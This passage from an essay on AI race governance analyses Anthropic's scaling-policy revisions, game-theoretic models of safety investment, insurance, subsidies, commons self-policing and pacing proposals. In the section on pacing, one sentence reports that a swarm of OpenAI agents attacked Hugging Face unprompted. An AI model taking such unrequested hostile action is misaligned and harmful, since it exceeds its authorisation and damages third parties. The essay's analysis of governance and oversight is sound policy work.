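| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards are not ready, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the exception to cover a rival that is about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the threats that current security must withstand |
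| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the general commitment to pause and adds public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Makes clear that the company remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Guarantees fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

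Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised that the company would not train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But Anthropic judged its own compliance. In notes on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The company deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but it forfeited nothing for them.

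The promise did have effects. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Rivals would follow like this in the assurance version of the game, but publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so their imitation is weak evidence that they would follow a pause.

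Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the commitment is a collective action problem. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if Anthropic paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that Anthropic's tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had little interest in regulation, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Any bond has this weakness if the party that posted it also decides whether the promise was broken.

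The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on model risks every three to six months. Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, nearly three months early, the company completed a goal to match outside testers at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. An outside reviewer checks the risk reports only in limited circumstances, though the company also promises a third-party review roughly once a year of whether it has followed its main procedures.

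Some of the new commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it either can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to adopt it too but might not delay.

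Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles a reciprocal bond, but Anthropic forfeits no money if it breaks the promise. It also decides for itself whether the evidence of competitors' precautions is strong enough, and a single competitor whose precautions it cannot verify would release it from the promise.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company was committing itself irrevocably, but he points out that it could always revise the policy. Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting that impression and report that some people now trust its commitments less. Williams and Freund themselves had already thought the company unlikely to pause. They first reacted negatively to the change but came to think that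 openly dropping a commitment was better than keeping one the company would not follow. They also note that the change did not weaken any existing safeguard.

Williams and Freund worry mainly that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have caused a scandal, whereas a report that admits to high risk and defends going ahead would not. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have bound itself further in less burdensome ways, for instance by promising a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

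Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic started with strict future safeguards and could relax them if its rivals did not match them. Under version 3, it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Both policies are conditional, but they can lead to different outcomes in the assurance version of the game. Two developers that each invest until the other cuts will both get a payoff of 6, while two that each wait for the other to invest will both get 3.

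### What one company's restraint achieves

Anthropic claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe as well as hurt the company. In Gan's model of a race among three labs, if one lab almost stops its capabilities research, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to such research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas a common rule binding all three labs would lower it to 6 percent. One lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk.

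Most of the shortfall comes from the danger that the other two labs create. Each lab creates a third of the hazard, so if the rivals did not respond at all, the probability would still fall to about 61 percent. The rivals slow down a little because each now has about an even chance of winning the prize, and being faster would raise its expected earnings by a smaller proportion. Milder restraint achieves a similar share of the benefit. A lab that cuts its research to 10 percent of its computing power gets 30 percent of the benefit of a common rule at that level.

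On these figures, a lone pause does some good, contrary to Anthropic's fear. But all the labs in the model are equally careful, and none uses another's safety research. If the lab that paused were the most careful, or if its research made its rivals' models safer, its pause would achieve less and might do harm. The model also omits the main political argument for pausing, made by Williams and Freund, that a company that gave up revenue would credibly signal danger and might prompt governments to act.

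Anthropic later held back though no rule required it to. Scripps News reports that in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Its chief executive described the delays as costly and said that no particular safety risk had prompted the postponement. He also called for mandatory testing of advanced models, which partly answers the complaint about regulation. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it.

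Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Perhaps shareholders think that a careful company loses less than the game assumes, so that a company investing in safety alone gets a payoff above 1. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short delay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. Without a bond, rivals have to guess which it will do next.

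### Compulsory liability insurance

The Institute for Law & AI proposes compulsory liability insurance. It would apply to every developer, so careful developers would not be the only ones bound by it. Insurers would have reason to inspect their customers and charge the careless ones more.

In the two-developer game, the surcharge for cutting safety investment must exceed 2 to deter a developer from cutting. If cutting raises the probability of an accident by one percentage point, an insurer's expected claims rise by 1 percent of the cover. A policy that covers 50 justifies a surcharge of only 0.5, so the developer still cuts. The cover would have to exceed 200, the same figure as for liability without insurance. Insurance can give a developer with few assets the same incentive, but only if an insurer will sell it enough cover.

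Insurers also need to know how careful their customers are. If careful and careless developers pay the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, because a developer no longer risks its own assets. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers of companies that use AI cannot tell which models their customers run or whether their claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. Compulsory insurance would therefore depend on audits much like those it is meant to replace, though the insurer would lose money by choosing a lenient auditor.

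AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Insurers should be able to learn to price these everyday errors as claims accumulate. But they have no past claims to help them price a catastrophe that has never happened, and a large enough one would bankrupt the insurer too.

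Insurance also covers only harms for which a developer is legally liable. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that under current American law, developers are generally liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few precautions against the newest dangers are well established, so requiring insurance would achieve little unless legislators also widened liability.

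An insurer that covers the whole industry might directly help with the collective action problem. A post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares it to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. A homeowner who fireproofs his house also protects the houses next door but isn't paid for doing so, while the insurer saves on claims from all of them. An insurer of every AI developer could similarly profit by paying for safety research that no developer would fund alone. If several insurers divided the market, each would get only part of the benefit of the research it funded.

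Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making each company partly liable for its peers' catastrophic failures, which would give them a reason to monitor one another and share safety research. Many large American law firms already belong to mutual insurers despite competing for clients. Nuclear power is a closer precedent. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all American power reactors to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor.

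This comes close to reciprocal bonding, but if two developers split every claim equally, the one that caused the harm pays only half, which halves its reason to be careful. The other has to pay for a failure it could not prevent. Shared liability therefore needs a mutual insurer that can charge careless members more or, in countries where developers must be insured to operate, expel them.

Two other proposals would collect money before a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up collateral and a separate legal entity holds it. The developer pays the investors regular interest, and they lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurs. Regulators could require such a bond as a condition of a licence. The bond works like insurance, in that the investors bear the loss and the developer has a reason to be careful only if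 they charge it more for taking risks.

Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. Developers would pay it whether or not an accident happened, so the incentive would not depend on a court surviving to award damages. But if the fee depended on compute alone, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for models of the same size. The fee would then encourage developers to train smaller models, but not to test them more thoroughly.

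## Penalties, subsidies and prizes

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-developer game requires a change in the developers' payoffs. Penalties and rewards can provide this, whereas audits change what people know about a developer. A government can penalize developers for cutting safety investment, pay them to invest in safety, or reduce the prize that makes them hurry.

### Charges and subsidies

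Since cutting gains a developer 2 in the prisoner's dilemma version, a certain charge of more than 2 on cutting makes investing the better choice for both, and so does a subsidy of more than 2 for investing. If either is set at 2.5, the payoffs are as follows:

| | Charge of 2.5 on cutting | Subsidy of 2.5 for investing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy applies to A and B | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 8.5, B gets 8.5 |
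| Cost to the government | 0 | 5 |
| Policy applies only to A | A gets 1, B gets 8 | A gets 3.5, B gets 8 |
| Policy applies only to A, assurance version | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 8.5, B gets 6 |

If a charge works, nobody cuts and the government collects nothing, whereas it must keep paying a subsidy for as long as it wants developers to invest. It could recover the money by taking a flat 2.5 from every developer, whether or not they invest. An investor would then end up with 6 and a lone cutter with 5.5, the same as under the charge. A subsidy that developers fund themselves therefore gives them the same payoffs as a charge, though it may be easier to get through a legislature.

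A cheaper subsidy works in the assurance version. Suppose the government promises 2.5 only to a developer that invests while its rival cuts. That developer would get 3.5, rather than the 3 it would get by cutting too. Investing is already better when the rival invests, so both developers invest and the government never has to pay. The promise fails in the prisoner's dilemma version, because each developer would still cut to get 8 if its rival invested.

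If the policy applies only to developer A, the charge lowers A's payoff from 3 to 1, while the subsidy raises it to 3.5. Companies with foreign rivals are therefore likely to welcome subsidies and oppose charges. In the assurance version, either policy works even if it applies to only one developer, because the other prefers to follow.

Both policies require someone to tell developers who invest in safety from those who cut it. A regulator has to find the cut before it can impose a charge, whereas a developer seeking a subsidy supplies the evidence itself and has a reason to present ordinary work as safety work. If half of all cutters collected the subsidy, it would have to exceed 4 to change their behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality, so a subsidy may pay for work that the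 developer would have done anyway.

The regulator must also know how large the charge should be. A developer's gain from cutting safety investment depends partly on how dangerous it believes its own system to be, and a developer confident in its system thinks it loses a lot by waiting. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that Pigouvian taxes, which charge a company for the harm it imposes on others, do not achieve the best outcome because the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. The paper proposes a two-stage permit instead. The regulator first decides whether a system can be released immediately or must undergo a controlled trial, then uses the trial results to approve or withdraw it.

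Making developers liable for accidents rather than for their conduct would remove the need to observe their safety work, but a developer might ignore the risk of a disaster so large that nobody would be left to sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability can still deter that developer, because a flaw that could cause such a disaster could also cause a smaller one that the developer would have to pay for, and the developer cannot tell in advance which it is risking.

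### Races as tournaments

In a tournament, pay depends on rank. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the AI race as an extreme case, an all-pay contest in which every competitor bears its own costs and only the winner gets the prize.

The wider the gap between the prizes for first and second place, the more a developer expects to lose by testing longer. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, and that an extra month of testing lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent. The month reduces the developer's expected winnings by 8, a tenth of the gap between the prizes. If coming first were worth 70 and coming second 50, the loss would be only 2, although the total prize money would be the same. Adding 30 to both of the original prizes would leave the loss at 8.

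Developers can narrow the gap without anyone measuring safety by pooling part of their payoffs. If the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma version pool 60 percent of their payoffs and split the pool equally, a lone cutter gets 5.9 and a lone investor gets 3.1. Investing is then better whether the rival invests (6 against 5.9) or cuts (3.1 against 3). Pooling any share above four-sevenths has the same effect. In the assurance version, a developer needs to be only one-third confident that its rival will invest, down from two-thirds, if they pool half of their payoffs.

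Sharing rewards in this way reduces effort, as it does in Holmstrom's teams. That is useful when the effort goes into getting ahead, but it would also give developers less reason to make better products. A smaller prize for winning gives them no new reason to prevent harm to outsiders.

Choi and colleagues therefore recommend combining liability with a smaller advantage for the first firm to deploy. A firm ignores harm it does not pay for and benefits that go to its customers, so its incentives are right when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm receives a quarter of the benefits and should pay for a quarter of the harm, since full liability would make it too cautious.

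The first firm's advantage comes partly from user data that improve its model and partly from customers' switching costs. Choi and colleagues concede that governments may have few ways to reduce this advantage, and they think direct rules on early deployment may be warranted.

### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause narrows the gap by contract. In 2020, O'Keefe and co-authors proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

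Suppose capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity (how much a firm minds losing) is 0.5. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, or 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If both firms have pledged half of the prize and value a donated dollar at 60 cents, losing matters less, because half of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. The leader therefore raises its safety to 0.64. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.51 even though it gives half of the prize away, and the other firm's rises from 0.2 to 0.35. If both firms pledged about 71 percent, the leader would take every precaution.

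This works only if firms value the donations enough. In the paper's main example, firms that do not yet know who is ahead gain from pledging the whole prize if they value a donated dollar at roughly 60 cents or more. In more dangerous races a lower value would be enough, because firms expect to gain less from racing. The model also assumes that every firm would lose everything in a disaster. A firm that expected others to bear most of the harm would hurry less under the clause but might still test too little.

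Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause, like the reciprocal bonds, take effect only if every competitor signs. A single company could therefore block it by refusing. The clause may also be hard to enforce, because a company with profits on this scale might be powerful enough to thwart the courts.

### The price of computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether governments or cloud companies could make the race safer by changing the price of computing power. In their model, each developer divides the computing power it buys between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. Let *X*ₛ be the amount it uses for safety and *X*ₚ the amount it uses for performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

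*X*ₛ^*α* / *X*ₚ^(*θβ*)

*α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a developer quadruples the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster halve if *θ* is 2 and rise by 41 percent if *θ* is 0.5.

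When the developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. A tax on AI chips could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. It is hard to tell which, because researchers know much less about how safety improves with computing power than about how performance does.

Subsidising one developer can help if the subsidy is very large. Its rivals can then barely compete, so the developer can devote cheap computing power to safety, and the probability of a disaster falls towards zero. This result depends on the prize being fixed. If a developer also valued greater performance for its own sake, it might use the subsidy to go faster.

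A smaller subsidy can backfire because the developer also spends more on performance, and a higher-performing system is harder to make safe. In one set of examples, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidy halves the price of computing power. When *θ* is high, giving no subsidy is best. When it is moderately high, subsidising the stronger developer is best, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. When it is low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is better than subsidising the stronger one, because a subsidy to the stronger would push the weaker to cut corners.

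Subsidising the more careful developer is not always best. If "careful" means believing that safety is hard to achieve, subsidising that developer is reliably better only when its rival is far more complacent and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it means expecting a greater loss from a disaster, subsidising the *less* careful developer is often better. The subsidy gives that developer an advantage, so it feels less pressure to cut corners, and its careful rival will not cut many corners to catch up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them.

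### Minimum safety standards

A minimum standard forbids carelessness instead of putting a price on it. If both developers in the game had to invest, each would get 6. But often one company develops a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, and a standard that binds only one of them can have perverse effects.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how. Suppose a product earns 2 for each unit of safety, and the two companies have agreed to split the revenue equally. Each pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2, and makes a profit of 1.5.

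Now suppose the law requires the adapter to deliver a product with at least 1.8 units. The developer can choose to add none, knowing that the adapter will then have to supply all 1.8. The developer then earns 1.8, the adapter earns 0.18, and the product is less safe than without the law.

If the law instead requires at least 1.2 units from the developer and 2.5 in the finished product, safety rises to 2.5. The developer earns 1.78 and the adapter 1.66, so both are better off than without regulation. Each wanted the other to do more, and the law commits both to doing so.

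Tsoy finds no such backfiring in his model of a provider and several competing customers. A standard below the level the market already delivers changes nothing, and a higher one does not reduce anyone's safety investment. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In his model, the provider negotiates its fees after doing its safety work, so it can charge customers for part of what that work saves them. A weak standard for customers is therefore most likely to backfire when the provider's share of revenue is fixed in advance.

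Very strict standards may deter customers from using the model or drive the provider out of business. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes, so his results have little bearing on a race to build dangerous systems. Gan's results are more relevant. In his model, requiring labs to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety leads them to go faster.

### Fewer firms, fewer resources or a public competitor

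A government could also change who competes and what resources they have. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each of these policies helps only in some circumstances.

In their model, firms hurry more when there are more of them, so consolidation makes the race safer. Jensen and colleagues' very large subsidy has much the same effect because it leaves only one serious competitor. Limiting each firm's resources makes AGI safer only when there are so many firms that AGI is no longer worth reaching, and makes it more dangerous when there are fewer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026).

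A firm that can credibly commit to going more slowly may benefit, because its competitors then have less reason to hurry. The benefit depends on how much they slow down in response, which in Gan's model is only a little.

A government could enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed, which would encourage private firms to be more cautious. The government would have to keep that priority even if its project fell behind. If it also wanted to win, its project would be another competitor and would make the race riskier.

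### The argument for positive incentives

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for rewarding safety because American politicians are currently reluctant to impose mandates. Tax credits impose no compliance costs, and their supporters don't have to defend restricting American companies. They could also pay for the research that regulators need before they can write good standards.

The largest AI companies have plenty of money, and Arbel argues that the problem is how they allocate it. He says OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had at the time, but later left the team with only 1 to 2 percent. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged well-funded drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected. A tax credit for customers who buy certified AI systems could also influence foreign developers that sell to Americans,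 much as energy-efficiency credits led foreign manufacturers to redesign their appliances.

Arbel recognises that developers might pass off capabilities work as safety research to collect subsidies. He thinks elaborate schemes to do this would be irrational if the subsidies were modest, especially given the risk to a company's reputation. That may be too optimistic, since developers could easily reclassify work that improves both safety and performance.

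He also suggests prestigious prizes, such as a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would use the labs' competitiveness to promote safety at little public expense. His evidence is suggestive at best. Workplaces in a voluntary American safety programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages, but safer workplaces are more likely to join. Volvo made three-point seat belts standard in 1959 and let its competitors use the design, but wearing them took decades to become a universal habit.

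Modest rewards could still matter a great deal in the assurance version of the game. A subsidy of 1 for investing lowers the confidence a developer needs in its rival from two-thirds to one-third, though it has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma version.

### A common rule on pace

A common rule on pace would limit how fast every developer could advance. Neither developer in the game could then gain by moving ahead while the other held back, so each would compare a payoff of 6 with one of 3 and have reason to support the rule. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita likewise concludes that companies may call for regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. A slower pace would also give researchers more time to work on keeping AI under control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing shortens that time,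 takes resources from the work and encourages secrecy.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, considers "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional version. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to shift staff and computing power to safety research or to deploying existing AI more widely. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

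Regulators could set the limit too strictly, which would delay new medicines and economic growth. Firms may also be waiting too long already, hoping to learn from their rivals' launches. In the case that Choi and colleagues analyse most fully, a successful launch earns a firm as much as an unsafe one costs it. When the probability that a system is unsafe is a little above one-half, firms can launch earlier than would maximise their joint profits. When it is somewhat higher, they can launch too late, and a rule that delayed every launch could make this worse. Above about 73 percent, no firm would launch early anyway, so the rule would be unnecessary.

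A common pace could also protect incumbents, because the leader would stay ahead and newcomers could not catch up by working faster. The companies might also profit at the public's expense, since the pace that maximises their joint profits may not be best for the public. IFP warns against creating a regulator that is likely to be misused. Its proposal to direct computing power towards wider use would at least give the public more of the benefits of existing AI.

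Foreign rivals are a harder problem. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a national rule that doesn't bind foreign developers works like a charge on developer A alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

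But *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If so, national restraint could lead a rival to hold back too. IFP recommends preparing for both possibilities. It would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States a longer lead and more time to manage the risks. It would also use talks with China to develop joint guidelines.

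Finally, somebody has to check that developers keep to the limit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, presumably because a developer that exceeds the limit at that point may win before anyone can respond. Verification technology is also immature. IFP wants government and industry to prototype it together and to build a data centre where inspectors could verify all the computing.

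## Monitoring among competitors

AI developers could agree on a limit to the pace of development without a government imposing one. They would check on each other and punish anyone who broke the limit, as villages have done with shared resources for centuries. This would answer the sceptic's complaint that nobody has both the power and the motive to enforce a limit, because the companies would enforce it themselves.

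### How villages police themselves

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that many people share. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture benefits but leaves less grass for everyone else. Many economists therefore expected users to ruin such resources unless a government took control or divided them into private property. Ostrom found communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had kept shared resources in good condition for generations, and compared them with communities that had failed to do so.

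In the lasting communities, everyone knew who could use the resource, and the rules suited local conditions. Most users had a say in changing the rules and could settle disputes cheaply, and the government let them run their own affairs. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. People who broke rules faced graduated sanctions, light for a first or minor offence and heavier for a repeated or serious one.

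A light first penalty lets someone who made a mistake or had a desperate week stay in the arrangement. False accusations also do much less harm than they would under permanent retaliation.

Monitoring and punishing are themselves contributions to a public good, so people can free ride on them too, which makes it puzzling that anyone monitors. When a villager spends the evening watching the shared pasture, or makes an enemy by confronting a neighbour who cheats, everyone who uses the pasture benefits.

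Suppose a developer in the prisoner's dilemma version of the game can give up 1 unit of payoff to reduce its rival's by 3. If a developer expects to be punished for cutting safety investment while its rival invests, it does better to invest, because it would get 6 instead of 5. Without punishment, it would get 8 by cutting. But punishing would reduce the payoff of the developer that invested from 1 to 0. If the game ends there, it won't punish, and the one that cut knows this. If the game continues, punishing may be worthwhile, because a rival that goes back to investing raises the punisher's payoff from 3 to 6 in every later period. With three developers, if one cuts, each of the other two would prefer that the other do the punishing.

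The communities Ostrom studied avoided this problem by making monitoring easy or by paying people to do it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who caught people grazing too many cows kept half of the fine. Spanish farmers who took turns drawing water from a canal needed hardly any paid monitors, because the farmer whose turn came next was already waiting there and would notice if the previous one took too long.

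Case studies cannot prove that these rules caused the communities' success, though Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for most of the rules. The villagers also had advantages that AI companies lack. Their families expected to be neighbours for generations, and they could easily see each other's cows.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

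Experiments can separate the effects of talking from those of punishing. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner gave groups of eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared one, whose return fell as the group put more into it. People tended to put too much into the shared investment, as herders tend to overgraze a common pasture. In some versions, a participant could pay a fee to impose a larger fine on someone else. The table shows what fraction of the maximum possible gain from the shared investment the groups achieved when each person had 25 tokens.

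| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
| Punish without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with punishment that the researchers imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with punishment that the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Talking helped a great deal, although nobody could enforce what the group agreed. It should have made no difference in a prisoner's dilemma among purely self-interested players. Punishment without talk left groups worse off, because the fees and fines exceeded what the group gained. Participants had no agreed standard to enforce, and some fined others in what looked like revenge.

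The groups that chose their own sanctions did best and rarely had to use them. This result comes from only a few groups, and those that voted for sanctions may have been more cooperative to begin with. Groups that could have adopted sanctions but chose not to did about as well as those that had only talked.

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would pay to punish others when they had nothing to gain by it. Four people each received 20 tokens a round. Each token a member contributed to a common project paid every member 0.4, so the group received 1.6 while the contributor had a net loss of 0.6. In half of the rounds, participants could see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce one another's earnings.

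| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 19% | 58% |
| Same group throughout | 38% | 85% |

People punished free riders even when the researchers regrouped them at random after every round, so someone else would probably benefit if the free rider's behavior improved. Leaving punishment to others is therefore a less serious problem among people than theory predicts. Punishment was expensive at first, but in the groups that stayed together, it paid for itself in later rounds.

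These results may not extend to companies. Participants seem to have punished out of anger, while managers have to explain to shareholders why they spent money on hurting a rival. Participants also couldn't retaliate when they were punished. When Nikiforakis (2008) let them retaliate in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, people punished less and contributions fell. An AI company could retaliate if it felt its rivals had punished it unfairly.

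### Chemical firms and nuclear operators

In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, accidents and handling dangerous substances. But in its first decade, the programme relied mainly on members to assess themselves, and the association did not expel firms that fell short.

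King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical firms. Members did not improve faster than nonmembers, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more for their size and sector were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that it is hard for an industry to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because poor performers join to benefit from the program's reputation and then do little to improve.

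Members and non-members may have differed in other ways, but later work by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) points in the same direction. They estimated that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Their companion study found that participation reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. Members may have kept the promises that benefited them, since an explosion damages the company's own plant while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours.

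In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute worked. Teams that included staff from other companies' plants inspected each plant every year or two and graded it. The institute kept the reports from the public, but it revealed the grades to the assembled chief executives, so a poor performer had to face its peers. The industry's mutual insurer took the grades into account when it set premiums.

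A government regulator that could shut plants down reinforced the institute's peer pressure. At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, that pressure became much more effective after the regulator acted. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute's president then sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the chief executive soon left.

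The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. Some of the credit must go to the regulator, which had also become stricter. Every operator belonged to the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

The most obvious difference between the two schemes is that nuclear operators were inspected independently and had something to lose from a bad inspection. They also had less reason to cheat, because most sold electricity in territories where they had no competitor, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety from customers. An operator that cut corners alone took no business from its careful peers, while an accident at any plant could have closed them all. So their situation was much closer to the assurance version of the game, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers.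 We cannot tell from two cases how much each difference mattered, but expecting peer review alone to do as much for AI as it did for nuclear power would be rash.

### The proposals to pace AI

In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted a government to help make a slowdown verifiable, and did not ask their employers to agree on one privately.

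On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, without halting it, so that work on safety could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

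1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check whether it follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

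Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what its rivals do, whereas the reciprocal bonds take effect only if every developer posts one. This step also sacrifices much less than a pause would, since a company can let evaluators in and continue development at full speed. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors work for an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and Amodei's evaluators have no such authority behind them.

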